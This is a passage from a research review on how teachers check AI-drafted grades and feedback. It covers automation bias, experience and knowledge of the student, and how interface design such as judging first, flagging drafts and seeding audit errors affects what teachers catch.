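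The task was also much easier than reviewing an essay. The teachers didn't have to judge the student's work themselves, because the list already contained those judgments. They reviewed only one suggested score, in a survey that took a median of seven minutes, and no real student received the result. Teachers might take more care if they had to face the student the next day, or less if they had already reviewed dozens of essays that evening.

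Goulas and colleagues reply that they made the task easy on purpose. If the fair score had been debatable, a teacher might have kept the AI's 5 out of uncertainty. Because the fair score was obvious, any extra reluctance to change the AI's score must come from the label. This is a good defense of the comparison between labels, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real essay. The researchers say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on AI or prompt teachers to think more independently.

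### Other experiments on AI's influence

Few other experiments compare the same judgment under a human and an AI label, and their results vary. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The study found no evidence that they favored the human answers. The participants weren't teachers, and they were evaluating answers, not someone else's marking of them.

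Older research has found effects in both directions. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), on college admissions, contrasts this with "algorithm appreciation", in which lay people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Differences in experience may matter. The Greek teachers saw only one AI score, so they had no chance to lose confidence in the system over time, as a teacher using it all year might.

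Most experiments with teachers don't vary whether a judgment is labeled as coming from AI or from a person. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), for example, ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones scored 50 essays, then saw an AI's scores and explanations and could revise their own scores. This design can measure how much the AI influences teachers' scores, but not whether a colleague's scores would have influenced them as much.

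In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, tutors judged short messages of praise. GPT-4's wrong verdicts led tutors who saw them to make significantly more errors than tutors who worked without AI (66% against 52%). But most of those errors would have happened anyway, so they can't all be attributed to deference to AI.

The largest shift in teachers' scores comes from a different kind of AI output, a report on how much of a paper AI wrote. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language course paper about online education, with a fictitious report that put the AI-written share at either 7% or 87%. Some versions of the report also highlighted four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red and prompted teachers to review them.

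| Report | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 7% AI, no highlighting | 73.3 |
| 7% AI, red highlighting | 71.9 |
| 87% AI, no highlighting | 60.6 |
| 87% AI, red highlighting | 51.6 |

Teachers scored the same paper more than 20 points lower because of the report. They seem to have drawn a conclusion from it and carried that into the rest of their marking. Simple anchoring can't explain the drop, since the higher number led to lower scores. Some of the drop is defensible, because a teacher who believes a chatbot wrote the paper has grounds for giving it less credit for originality. But ratings of its logical structure also fell, from 4.49 to 2.89 out of 7, even though the logic of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

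Du and colleagues chose an extreme contrast, and only 16 of the teachers had used an AI-detection or AI-plagiarism tool before. No group read the paper without a report, and none heard the same suspicion from a colleague. A colleague's note saying "I'm fairly sure a chatbot wrote this" might have harmed the student just as much. The experiment is strong evidence that a machine's claim can distort how teachers read a text, but it doesn't show that the claim has to come from a machine to have this effect.

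Other results suggest that teachers don't always defer to AI. In *CoGrader* (2025), instructors marking project reports with AI suggestions adjusted or overrode an average of 64% of the AI's scores and comments, and added about five comments of their own to each report. Frequent changes aren't necessarily good ones, though. The instructors' average scores were higher than the reference scores on four of the five reports, by as much as 4.8 points.

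Teachers may also side with an AI because they agree with its judgment, not because it comes from AI. *Human or AI?* (2025) describes teachers who saw three unlabeled scores for each of ten samples of student design work: a teaching assistant's, an AI's and a hybrid. The assistant's score was the most popular for six samples and the AI's for the other four.

### Why a teacher might leave a draft alone

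Automation bias is one of several explanations for the high share of drafts that teachers send unchanged, such as the 77.8% on Tutoria. The simplest alternative is that many drafts are good enough, and a teacher who sends a sound comment as written is not showing bias. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated AI corrections on essays by learners of English. In each batch, they marked no more than two comments as failing to tell the student what to do. The teachers often disagreed about other qualities, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

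Another explanation for deference is the effort of correcting the AI, which is difficult to separate from trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favorable attitude to AI. The effect of attitude suggests that bias plays a part as well as effort. Similarly, in Greece, deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology.

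A heavy workload can make even a small effort too much. Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, recalls coming back from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. Before having an AI tool, Swanson marked such piles credit or no credit, so nobody noticed if a student was practicing something wrong. A teacher with that much to grade might send hundreds of AI comments unread despite a low opinion of AI. Sending them might also be better for the students than marking only credit or no credit.

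The Greek results suggest that the AI label explains relatively little of why teachers leave AI drafts unchanged. Even if the whole adjusted effect came from teachers who left the harsh 5 alone instead of giving an 8, the label would have led only about ten more teachers in every 100 to do so, and the study detected no effect for lenient scores. Tutoria teachers left nearly 78 of every 100 drafts unchanged. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Greek scores were all wrong and most Tutoria drafts may have been fine. But the label would need to have a far larger effect on comments than on scores to account for much of the 78.

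Teachers' decisions also don't look like the most extreme cases of automation bias. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarizes classic experiments in which people with a highly reliable automated aid followed it almost every time it gave a wrong instruction. The Greek teachers moved about halfway to the fair score, and the Michigan assistants overrode roughly one AI judgment in ten.

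Automation bias in the broader sense is easier to support, because teachers gave considerable weight to the AI's score of 5, which deserved none. They gave a colleague's 5 nearly as much weight, so making teachers more suspicious of AI might not help much. It could remove the extra 0.2 or 0.3 points of deference and still leave teachers' scores more than a point away from the fair score.

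## How experience and knowledge of the student affect overrides

On average, the Greek teachers corrected the wrong score about halfway, but teachers differ a great deal in how readily they change what an AI gives them. Experience is an obvious explanation, but it can mean years of teaching, subject knowledge, marking skill or familiarity with AI, which don't always go together. Someone who has taught for 25 years may never have used a language model, and a new teacher may know a lot of economics but have marked few essays. Each kind of experience could affect overrides, and not necessarily in the same direction.

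The platform logs are little help in separating the effects of experience from those of knowing the student. Borchers and colleagues had demographic information for only some of the Tutoria teachers, a group of 68 Brazilian educators with an average age of 37, and they mainly analyzed the text of the drafts. Most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Age, degrees and years of teaching in Greece

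In the Greek experiment, teachers corrected an overly harsh score less when it carried an AI label. Goulas and colleagues found that this effect didn't vary significantly with years of teaching, but it was significant in some other groups of teachers and not in their counterparts.

| Significant effect of the AI label | Extra distance from the fair score (points) | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
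| Under 51 | 0.46 | 51 or older |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 | Bachelor's degree only |
| Humanities | 0.53 | Science, technology and mathematics |
| High confidence with technology | 0.49 | Lower confidence with technology |

A significant effect among younger teachers and a nonsignificant effect among older ones don't prove that the two groups differ in how much they defer to AI.

Take age. The effect across all teachers was 0.30, so if the two age groups were about the same size, the effect among older teachers was roughly 0.14. Suppose each group's estimate has a standard error (a measure of how far chance is likely to throw it off) of 0.14, which is consistent with the published results. Researchers usually call an effect significant if it's about twice its standard error. The younger teachers' 0.46 easily passes and the older teachers' 0.14 doesn't. To find out whether the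 groups differ, though, we have to test the difference between them, 0.32, which has a larger standard error:

√(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20

The difference is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. These figures are reconstructed, but Goulas and colleagues similarly warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. They also compared teachers by gender, school location, study abroad and leniency, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will show a notable difference by chance.

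Finding no significant variation by years of teaching also doesn't prove that experience makes no difference. The teachers had taught for 20 years on average, so the sample probably included few beginners. If the researchers divided teachers at the median, as they seem to have done for age, they were mostly comparing established teachers with veterans, and first-year teachers might behave differently from both.

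Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers deferred more because their subjects leave more room for judgment. That explanation fits poorly with an exercise that came with a list of which answers were right. The exercises covered only mathematics, science and Greek, while the humanities teachers taught subjects such as theology, art, sociology and economics. Some may therefore have been marking a subject they didn't teach, and their deference could reflect a lack of subject knowledge. The result also isn't about teachers of writing, since teachers of Greek were in a separate category with primary teachers.

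### Trainee and experienced markers

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, by Xiao and colleagues, reports the experiment that gives the best evidence on marking skill. Ten trainee and five experienced teachers scored essays and could revise their scores after seeing an AI's. Chinese high school students had written the essays in English for a final exam, and experienced teachers had already scored them out of 20.

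The researchers measured agreement with those exam scores using quadratic weighted kappa:

Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The calculation squares the distance between two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Scorer | Without the other's help | After seeing the AI's scores |
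|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI | 0.73 | – |

The trainees improved most, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the AI raised them to the level of experts. Their evidence is that the trainees' 0.66 with AI did not differ significantly from the experienced teachers' 0.71 without it. With only 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

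Even after seeing the AI's scores, trainees agreed with the exam scores less than the AI did, so on average they would have done better to copy it. Some of their scores must have been less accurate because they overrode the AI or didn't move far enough toward its score. The experienced teachers ended up agreeing with the exam scores more than the AI did, which suggests that they knew when to disagree with it.

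That second conclusion is tentative, since the experienced teachers' improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The p-value matches a test that treats the five teachers' before and after scores as coming from ten different people. Comparing each teacher's own scores before and after might have given a clearer answer.

The experienced teachers also did better on essays where the AI's confidence in its score was low. Their agreement with the exam scores was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the trainees and 0.55 for the AI. If this holds more widely, marking skill matters most on the essays where the AI's scores are most in need of correction.

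No group rescored the essays without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reading them twice. The AI was also trained on other essays scored for the same exams, so it could have helped trainees match the exams' conventions without making them better judges of writing. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often either group overrode the AI, so we can't tell what share of the AI's errors each group caught.

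### Tutors who listened to the AI less

In the experiment on tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues also tested 48 non-tutors recruited through the research platform Prolific. Everyone completed a short lesson on effective praise before judging the messages. The table covers the version in which participants saw the AI's verdict without an explanation.

| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
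| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Wrong AI verdicts caught | 34% | 25% |
| Correct AI verdicts rejected | 21% | 13% |
| Correct with AI | 70% | 74% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the non-tutors did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts, so their extra catches may reflect skepticism more than expertise. The AI was right 80% of the time. Out of 100 verdicts, the tutors would catch about seven mistakes and reject 16 or 17 correct verdicts, while the non-tutors would catch five and reject 11. The tutors would thus catch two more mistakes but reject about six more correct verdicts.

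At the same rates, the tutors would do better than the other group only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. They seem to have been less influenced by the AI, but no better at telling its good verdicts from its bad ones. Without AI, the two groups did about equally well, overall and on the items the AI got wrong.

The overall advantage for non-tutors was not significant in this version (p = 0.097), but it was significant across all the versions Chen and colleagues tested. The tutors were also not veteran teachers. Their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the non-tutors, so the difference between the groups could have as much to do with age as with training.

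These results are consistent with the essay experiment. Without AI, Xiao and colleagues' experienced teachers scored essays much better than the trainees did, so they could improve on the AI's scores. The tutors had no such advantage over the public. Teachers' confidence in their own judgment helps only if that judgment is better than the AI's on the drafts they are reviewing, and a teaching qualification doesn't guarantee that.

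Radiology, where AI has long been used for second opinions on X-rays, gives another reason not to expect a teacher's years of experience alone to matter much. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reports that years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists benefited from AI.

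### Familiarity with AI and with the subject

Teachers who know AI well may get better drafts from it. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, secondary teachers with previous AI experience had smoother first attempts and wrote more focused rubrics for the assessment tool. They also let students see the AI's feedback and had them revise and resubmit their work. Teachers who believed AI could grade well were much more likely to use its feedback and keep it visible to students.

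They didn't necessarily catch more errors. The Greek teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the harsh AI score, although they rated their own confidence and the question wasn't specifically about AI. The same teachers may set up an AI tool well and then question it too little, but neither study measured both.

*Improving writing feedback quality and self-efficacy of pre-service teachers in Gen-AI contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that many future teachers lack classroom experience, confidence in giving feedback, and knowledge of how to use AI's suggestions. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University describes a two-week program in which 30 master's students in Chinese language education commented on student essays with ChatGPT's help. Because the instructors required them to revise ChatGPT's comments instead of copying them, how much they changed would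 show little about what they would do in ordinary marking.

No published study appears to have given the same AI comments to trainee and experienced teachers and compared what each group sent to students. The closest comparison, between graduate and undergraduate assistants on the machine learning course, doesn't show whose edits were better.

Researchers have paid even less attention to subject knowledge, though it clearly matters in individual cases. The reviewers who wrongly accepted the biology video's account over the AI's needed to know when DNA replicates, which they wouldn't have learned from decades of teaching English.

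### What the teacher knows and the model doesn't

Even an excellent marker who sees only the essay lacks information that the student's own teacher may have. The table gives examples of how that information could change the feedback.

| What the teacher may know | How it could change the feedback |
|---|---|
| Earlier drafts | Discard a suggestion to restore something the teacher asked the student to cut |
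| The student's current goal | Send one comment about paragraphing and leave out six sound ones about style |
| Illness or missed lessons | Explain an idea instead of asking why the student left it out |
| Language background | Explain a recurring verb error, or leave it for another week |
| Signs of copying | Ask how the student wrote the essay before commenting on its quality |

Goulas and colleagues collected Greek teachers' written reservations about AI grading, which were also mainly about students' individual circumstances. Teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties, abuse at home, parents' drug addiction, and lessons missed because a teacher was away. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt whose family would marry them off at 12 if they had to repeat a year.

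These remarks are about grades, and a good reason to change a grade isn't always a good reason to change the judgment behind it. Suppose an AI correctly marks an essay as lacking a counterargument, but the teacher knows the student was in the hospital when the class covered counterarguments. The teacher may decide not to deduct points, and may replace the AI's question with a short explanation. But marking the criterion as met would mislead the student, because the essay still has no counterargument.

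Teachers could put some of this knowledge in the prompt, such as the student's previous draft and current goal, and the model might then make fewer suggestions that they have to discard. Other facts, such as abuse at home, are too private to share with a feedback tool. Adding a student's background can also make the AI's feedback worse. When told that a student was an English learner, some models wrote less about argument and more about grammar.

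### The same comment for two students

Suppose two students, Tom and Leila, write nearly identical paragraphs arguing that school should start later. Each claims that tired students learn less but gives no evidence. The AI drafts the same comment for both: "What evidence could you add to show that tired students learn less?"

Tom has been working on evidence all term. His last essay had plenty, and he seems to have rushed this one. The comment suits him, so the teacher sends it unchanged.

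Leila's previous draft had three statistics she had copied from a website and couldn't explain. Her teacher told her to take them out and first make the argument in her own words, which she has now done. If the teacher sends the AI's comment, Leila will probably put the statistics back. So the teacher discards the comment and writes, "This is much clearer in your own words. Now explain why being tired makes it harder to learn."

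The AI was right that both paragraphs lacked evidence. A log would show that the teacher sent one AI comment unchanged and discarded the other. An outside expert who saw only the paragraphs might think the teacher needlessly replaced a sound AI comment on Leila's work with a worse one, but an expert who knew about her previous draft would think the teacher was right to replace it and that the new comment was better.

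Whether a comment is faulty can depend on the student, which makes catch rates and false overrides harder to measure. Researchers who judge AI drafts from the essay alone will underestimate teachers who make good use of what they know about their students, and will also miss some faulty comments that teachers should have caught.

### Favoritism and low expectations

Leila's teacher might instead discard the comment because Leila is still learning English and the teacher assumes that finding and explaining evidence would be too hard for her. The log would look the same, but Leila would lose a chance to learn something that Tom is expected to do, so the AI's draft would be better than the teacher's override.

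Teachers' knowledge of their students can lead them to judge work too generously or too harshly. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a large body of research on racial and gender bias in teachers' evaluations, as well as research on the halo effect, in which a teacher's past experience with a student affects how they judge new work. For example, a teacher may read a vague sentence as subtle if a strong student wrote it, but as confused if a weak student did.

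Regrading experiments show how hard it is to tell whether knowing a student makes teachers' grading more accurate or just more lenient. *Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (2025) describes studies on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, in which teachers rescored the same open-ended answers. Their scores often changed, and were slightly lower on average when the work was anonymous. Teachers who know the student may give credit for understanding that the answer expresses badly, or they may just be kinder. Fatigue may also have affected the scores. Gurung, Botelho and colleagues (2022) name all three possibilities in the title of their paper, *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?*

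AI feedback drafted without knowledge of the student could act as a check on the teacher's view of that student, but only if the teacher takes it seriously when the two conflict. *Confirmation bias and trust*, a study of science teachers who had tried several AI tools, found that they were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected AI to be absolutely correct even on questions without a single right answer, such as how to grade an open-ended response. The study covers teachers' opinions and attitudes, so it doesn't show how often they rejected sound advice.

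Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. A teacher who has read 20 good essays by a student has some reason to doubt an AI that calls the 21st incoherent, so rejecting its verdict isn't necessarily confirmation bias. The problem arises when the teacher checks only the verdicts they dislike. Suppose an AI says that two essays have no clear argument. The teacher rereads the one by a favorite student, finds an argument of sorts and overrides the AI. The other is by a student who usually struggles, so the teacher accepts the verdict without rereading the essay. Each decision might seem reasonable alone, but the teacher has held the two students to different standards.

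Trainee teachers trusted an AI's prediction of a student's grade much less when it differed from their own, even for students they had never met. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainees predict the final grades of 25 students from facts such as earlier grades, absences and study time. The trainees' predictions were less accurate when the two predictions differed, so some caution was justified, but they had no way of knowing whether they or the AI had made the bigger mistake.

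### A trial that varies the student's name

A publicly registered experiment should show whether AI reduces one kind of bias. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a plan for 3,000 teachers each to mark one real student's handwritten answers. The researchers randomly vary the name on the work. A third of the teachers mark without AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and a third get an AI assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance.

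If teachers score the same answers differently under different names, the trial can test whether AI narrows or widens the gap. The researchers planned to finish in July 2026, but the registry entry, last updated in January, lists no results.

The trial may miss small changes that AI makes to the gap. Suppose it uses two kinds of names, with 500 teachers for each kind in each of the three main groups. By a standard calculation, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller change could still matter to students who experience it on every assignment.

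A student's name may prompt assumptions about gender or ethnicity, but a teacher can't learn from it, for example, that the student has just rewritten the introduction. Even if the trial showed that AI reduces bias toward strangers, it wouldn't show what happens when teachers use AI to mark their own classes.

No published study appears to compare how teachers override AI-drafted feedback for students they know and students they don't. Researchers could run one by having teachers review drafts for their own students and for students in a colleague's class. Other teachers, with access to each student's earlier work, could then judge whether the AI draft or the teacher's version was better. Without these judgments, a higher override rate for known students could mean either better-informed feedback or more favoritism.

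### How radiologists combine their own information with AI's

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly, in medicine, whether experts can combine an AI's advice with information the AI lacks. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI did not have this history, which included vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

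The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, but these helped when the radiologists were unsure and made them less accurate when they were confident, and the two effects offset each other.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

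A teacher could make the second mistake with an essay. Suppose a clumsy opening makes the teacher think the odds are 3 to 1 that the student has misunderstood the question, and an equally reliable AI reaches the same conclusion. If the AI has independent evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If it's relying on the same opening, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. A teacher who feels much surer in that case because the AI agrees has counted the same evidence twice.

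The AI hasn't seen the student's previous draft, so what the teacher remembers about it is new information, like the clinical history. It deserves weight even when the AI's draft seems convincing. The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because five specialists can say whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but they couldn't decide from Leila's paragraph alone whether she should get the comment about evidence.

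## How the design of the review step changes what teachers override

A teacher who reads the AI's judgment first may find it hard to tell how much of their own opinion comes from the essay. Software can keep the two judgments separate by hiding the AI's until the teacher has recorded their own. It can also make drafts easier to check, flag doubtful ones, or test whether teachers catch mistakes. Researchers have tested few of these design choices separately, so much of the evidence is indirect.

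### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The most detailed evidence on having reviewers judge work before they see the AI's judgment comes from hiring. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes an experiment with a nonprofit in Ghana that recruits recent graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants answered six essay questions, such as what they considered an excellent education, and the nonprofit's staff and alumni graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. For 1,968 of the answers, the evaluator entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then had to enter a final one.

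| | Before seeing GPT-4's grade | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' average grade | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4's average grade | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Answers with the same grade from both | 36% | 48% |

When their grade differed from GPT-4's, evaluators changed it 28.5% of the time, usually by one point. They adopted GPT-4's exact grade in only 19% of these cases. The grades differed by about 1.4 points on average, so evaluators moved on average a little under a quarter of the way toward GPT-4's grade (0.285 × 1.1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.22).

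The Greek teachers, who saw a suggested score before entering their own, ended up about halfway between the suggestion and the fair score. The contrast with Ghana fits the idea that committing to a grade first reduces the influence of the AI's grade. But the two studies used different people, tasks and suggestions, and nobody in Ghana saw GPT-4's grade first, so the Ghana experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

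Evaluators were much more willing to lower their own grades than to raise them. They revised 62% of the grades that were above GPT-4's and 23% of those below. GPT-4's grades were usually higher than the evaluators', so an evaluator who had graded above GPT-4 had good reason to reconsider.

The evaluators who resisted the AI might have made better decisions by relying on it more. Awuah and colleagues randomly varied whose grades determined which applicants the nonprofit invited to interview. When evaluators graded alone, 21% of applicants eventually received an offer, compared with 25% when evaluators saw GPT-4's grades and 39% when GPT-4 graded alone. The interviewers didn't know which method had selected each applicant. GPT-4 passed many more applicants, which explains part of its advantage, but its grades also correlated more strongly with the interview results (0.35, compared with 0.07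 for evaluators alone).

The essays came from applicants, and the evaluators were choosing future teachers rather than helping students write. A grade that predicts a good interview isn't necessarily a fairer assessment of the essay. The experiment is much stronger evidence about how far people change a grade after committing to it than about how far a teacher should change one.

Grading before seeing the AI's help also takes time. Answers took 13% to 17% longer to grade with GPT-4's help, even though evaluators who knew they would get it spent about 10% less time on their first grade. A first grade is less useful as a check if the evaluator rushed it because they expected help.

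This would take longer with a long rubric. If a teacher took 10 seconds to record a judgment on each of 35 criteria, 120 essays would need nearly 12 extra hours. To save time, the teacher could judge only two or three important criteria, or only a sample of essays. For comments, the teacher could write down the essay's main problem before opening the AI draft. The teacher would then be less likely to forget the problem if the draft didn't mention it.

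### Empty and prefilled comment boxes

FeedbackWriter's comment boxes start empty. A prefilled box reverses what happens if the teacher does nothing.

Suppose an AI drafts 12 comments on an essay and the teacher has time to review seven. If the comment boxes are prefilled and one button sends everything, the student receives five comments the teacher hasn't reviewed. If the boxes start empty, the student receives none of those five, even if one is the most useful. Empty boxes reduce the risk of sending a bad comment but increase the risk of leaving out a good one.

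In the data-labeling experiment described earlier, extra work discouraged corrections. That gives some reason to prefer empty comment boxes to ones prefilled with the AI's comment, since keeping a prefilled comment always takes the least work. But inserting the AI's comment into an empty box takes only one click, and a hurried teacher can insert a dozen comments without reading them.

The Michigan assistants used about one in eight of the AI's drafts. The trial didn't test a version with prefilled boxes, so we don't know how many of the other drafts they would have deleted if the boxes had been prefilled. A stricter design would also leave FeedbackWriter's rubric checkboxes blank until the assistant had chosen.

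### Highlighted evidence and separate criteria

Before building the system, Lu and colleagues watched how experienced assistants gave feedback. The assistants read an essay for its overall flow, then took each criterion in turn, skimming for the relevant sentences, judging them and writing a comment. Finding these sentences took particularly long, and one assistant called the process "fatiguing". Highlighting the sentences removes much of the need to search for them.

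Highlighting helps most when the evidence is a passage the AI has found. The AI can't highlight a student's counterargument that it has overlooked, and the teacher may look only at the highlighted sentences. Highlighting can also make ordinary text look suspicious. In Du and colleagues' experiment, for example, the same paper received lower scores when it had red highlighting.

Reviewing one criterion at a time splits a vague task ("check this feedback") into smaller ones and makes it harder to skip part of the rubric by accident. But a single misunderstanding can produce several comments, which assistants then have to merge. Showing all the comments on one final screen would help the teacher notice repetition, contradictions and excessive length, though the teacher would have to read the comments again.

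Lu and colleagues attribute FeedbackWriter's benefits to the AI complementing the assistants' expertise, an interface that makes suggestions easy to review, and detailed rubrics that instructors had refined. The trial can't show how much each contributed, because it compared the whole system with one that had the same rubrics and stored comments but no AI suggestions. The highlighting, for example, may have contributed a lot to students' better revisions or nothing at all.

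### Clearer rubrics

Assistants changed far fewer judgments on the second Michigan essay than on the first. Lu and colleagues credit this to clearer rubrics, but the task and the assistants also changed. A study of physics marking better isolates the effect of giving a model more detailed guidance, because the same models marked the same answers with and without it.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Without the official solutions, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the solutions, they did this only twice, but the number of answers that deserved full marks and got zero from all five rose from 9 to 12.

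Giving a model the official solution helps it spot a wrong number, but the model may also treat the solution as a template and reject a good answer that looks different. In one case, the models rejected an answer of 9.361 yards when the official solution was 9.4. If the same happens with essays, a clearer rubric will leave the teacher with fewer errors where the model is too lenient and somewhat more where it is too strict. That may be worthwhile, since the Michigan assistants thought overly strict errors were easier to notice.

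A mistake in the marking guidance can spread to everything the models mark. When the researchers gave the models deliberately false solutions, the average error of their combined marks rose from 12.7% of the available marks to 31.6%. A teacher who checks the AI's marks against the same faulty rubric may well agree with them. Rubrics also take time to write, and more detail doesn't always help. On the physics essays, marking guidance made the models no better at telling which essays the human markers preferred, though those markers hardly agreed among themselves.

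### Explaining the AI's judgment

An explanation can show the teacher what the AI has overlooked, but a fluent one can also make a wrong judgment more convincing.

The follow-up trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in September 2025 should help show which effect is stronger. They hoped to recruit 1,500 schoolteachers for a nine-minute survey comparing no AI grade, an AI grade alone, and an AI grade with a one-sentence rationale and brief information about the task or rubric. Because they vary whether the AI's grade is accurate, they can measure whether an explanation helps teachers accept the right grades and reject the wrong ones.

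The trial was due to end in January 2026, but no results appear to be public. Its third version adds both a rationale and information about the task, so the trial won't separate their effects. A sentence about a short answer is also much easier to check than a paragraph of reasons about an essay.

An explanation can make teachers accept more of an AI's right grades and more of its wrong ones, so the two need to be counted separately. Suppose an AI grades 100 essays and gets 80 right. Without explanations, teachers accept 64 of the right grades and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 and 12. The final grades may be better overall because teachers reject fewer right grades, but more of the AI's mistakes get through. A study that reported only that total acceptance rose from 74 to 84 would not show either effect.

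The hiring experiment similarly doesn't show whether seeing GPT-4's rationale helped anyone catch a mistake, because it didn't establish which of GPT-4's grades were wrong. For half of the applications graded with GPT-4's help, evaluators saw the rationale, including why the answer didn't deserve the next grade up or down. Awuah and colleagues found that this made evaluators follow GPT-4 more often, but only on answers that detection software didn't class as AI-written. They speculate that evaluators who suspected AI use ignored the rationale because it showed that GPT-4 wasn't taking AI use into account.

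### Flagging drafts for closer review

A teacher who can't read every draft carefully could concentrate on those that software flags as doubtful. Even an imperfect predictor can help.

Suppose an AI drafts 100 comments, 20 of them faulty. The predictor flags 30 comments, including 12 of the faulty ones. Reading a comment carefully takes the teacher two minutes and catches three-quarters of the faults, while glancing at it takes 20 seconds and catches a quarter.

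| What the teacher does | Faults caught, out of 20 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 100 carefully | 15 | 200 minutes |
| Reads the 30 flagged drafts carefully and glances at the rest | 11 | 83 minutes |
| Reads 30 random drafts carefully and glances at the rest | 8 | 83 minutes |
| Reads the 30 flagged drafts carefully and sends the rest unread | 9 | 60 minutes |

The flags help the teacher catch three more faults than she would by choosing drafts at random for the same amount of time. But most of that gain disappears if she assumes unflagged drafts are safe. In the last row, eight faulty drafts reach students without review.

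The example assumes that the software predicts faults, but the Tutoria model predicted edits. Teachers edit sound drafts to shorten them, and they leave faulty drafts alone when they don't notice the fault. A model that learns from their edits will learn to flag wordy drafts and to treat errors that teachers usually miss as safe.

Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are faulty. Teachers edit four of these because of their faults and miss the other 16. They also edit 18 drafts that are wordy but not faulty. A model that perfectly predicted teachers' edits would flag those 22 drafts and find only four of the 20 faulty ones. A random choice of 22 drafts would contain 4.4 faulty ones on average, so in this case predicting edits would not help find errors. Training a model to predict errors requires someone to check a sample of drafts independently and record which ones are faulty.

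### Disagreement among several models

A review step can also direct teachers to the items on which several models' marks disagree most. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* tested this, using the average of the models' marks as the AI's mark. The table shows how closely the models' disagreement tracked the error in that average. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the items by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error.

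| Work marked | Correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Scientific plots | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement accounted for 59% of the marking error. If a person marked those answers, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all answers. Earlier AI models wrote these answers, so real students' mistakes might be harder or easier to detect.

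For graded or holistic work, the flag was little better than choosing items at random, and for essays it was worse. When two models give different marks on a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, but two different marks for an essay may both be reasonable. Models may also agree on an essay only because they all give a safe mark near the middle. The human markers agreed poorly with each other, which makes the essay result less certain but doesn't make the flag more useful to a teacher of writing.

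The method also can't find mistakes that all the models share. The 13 answers to which every model wrongly gave full marks produced no disagreement, so they would have been among the last to reach a person. The flag is free for a school that already uses several models, but a platform that uses one would have to pay for the others.

### Auditing the reviewers

A school can also check how well the review step is working, for example by adding deliberate errors to some AI drafts and calculating the share that teachers catch. If a teacher approves a comment containing one of these errors, the software has to stop it from reaching the student.

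A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a teacher catches. A teacher who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Ranking teachers on such results would be unfair, though pooling them across a department could be useful. The auditor also needs to include drafts that someone has confirmed are sound, because otherwise a teacher who rejects everything would get a perfect result.

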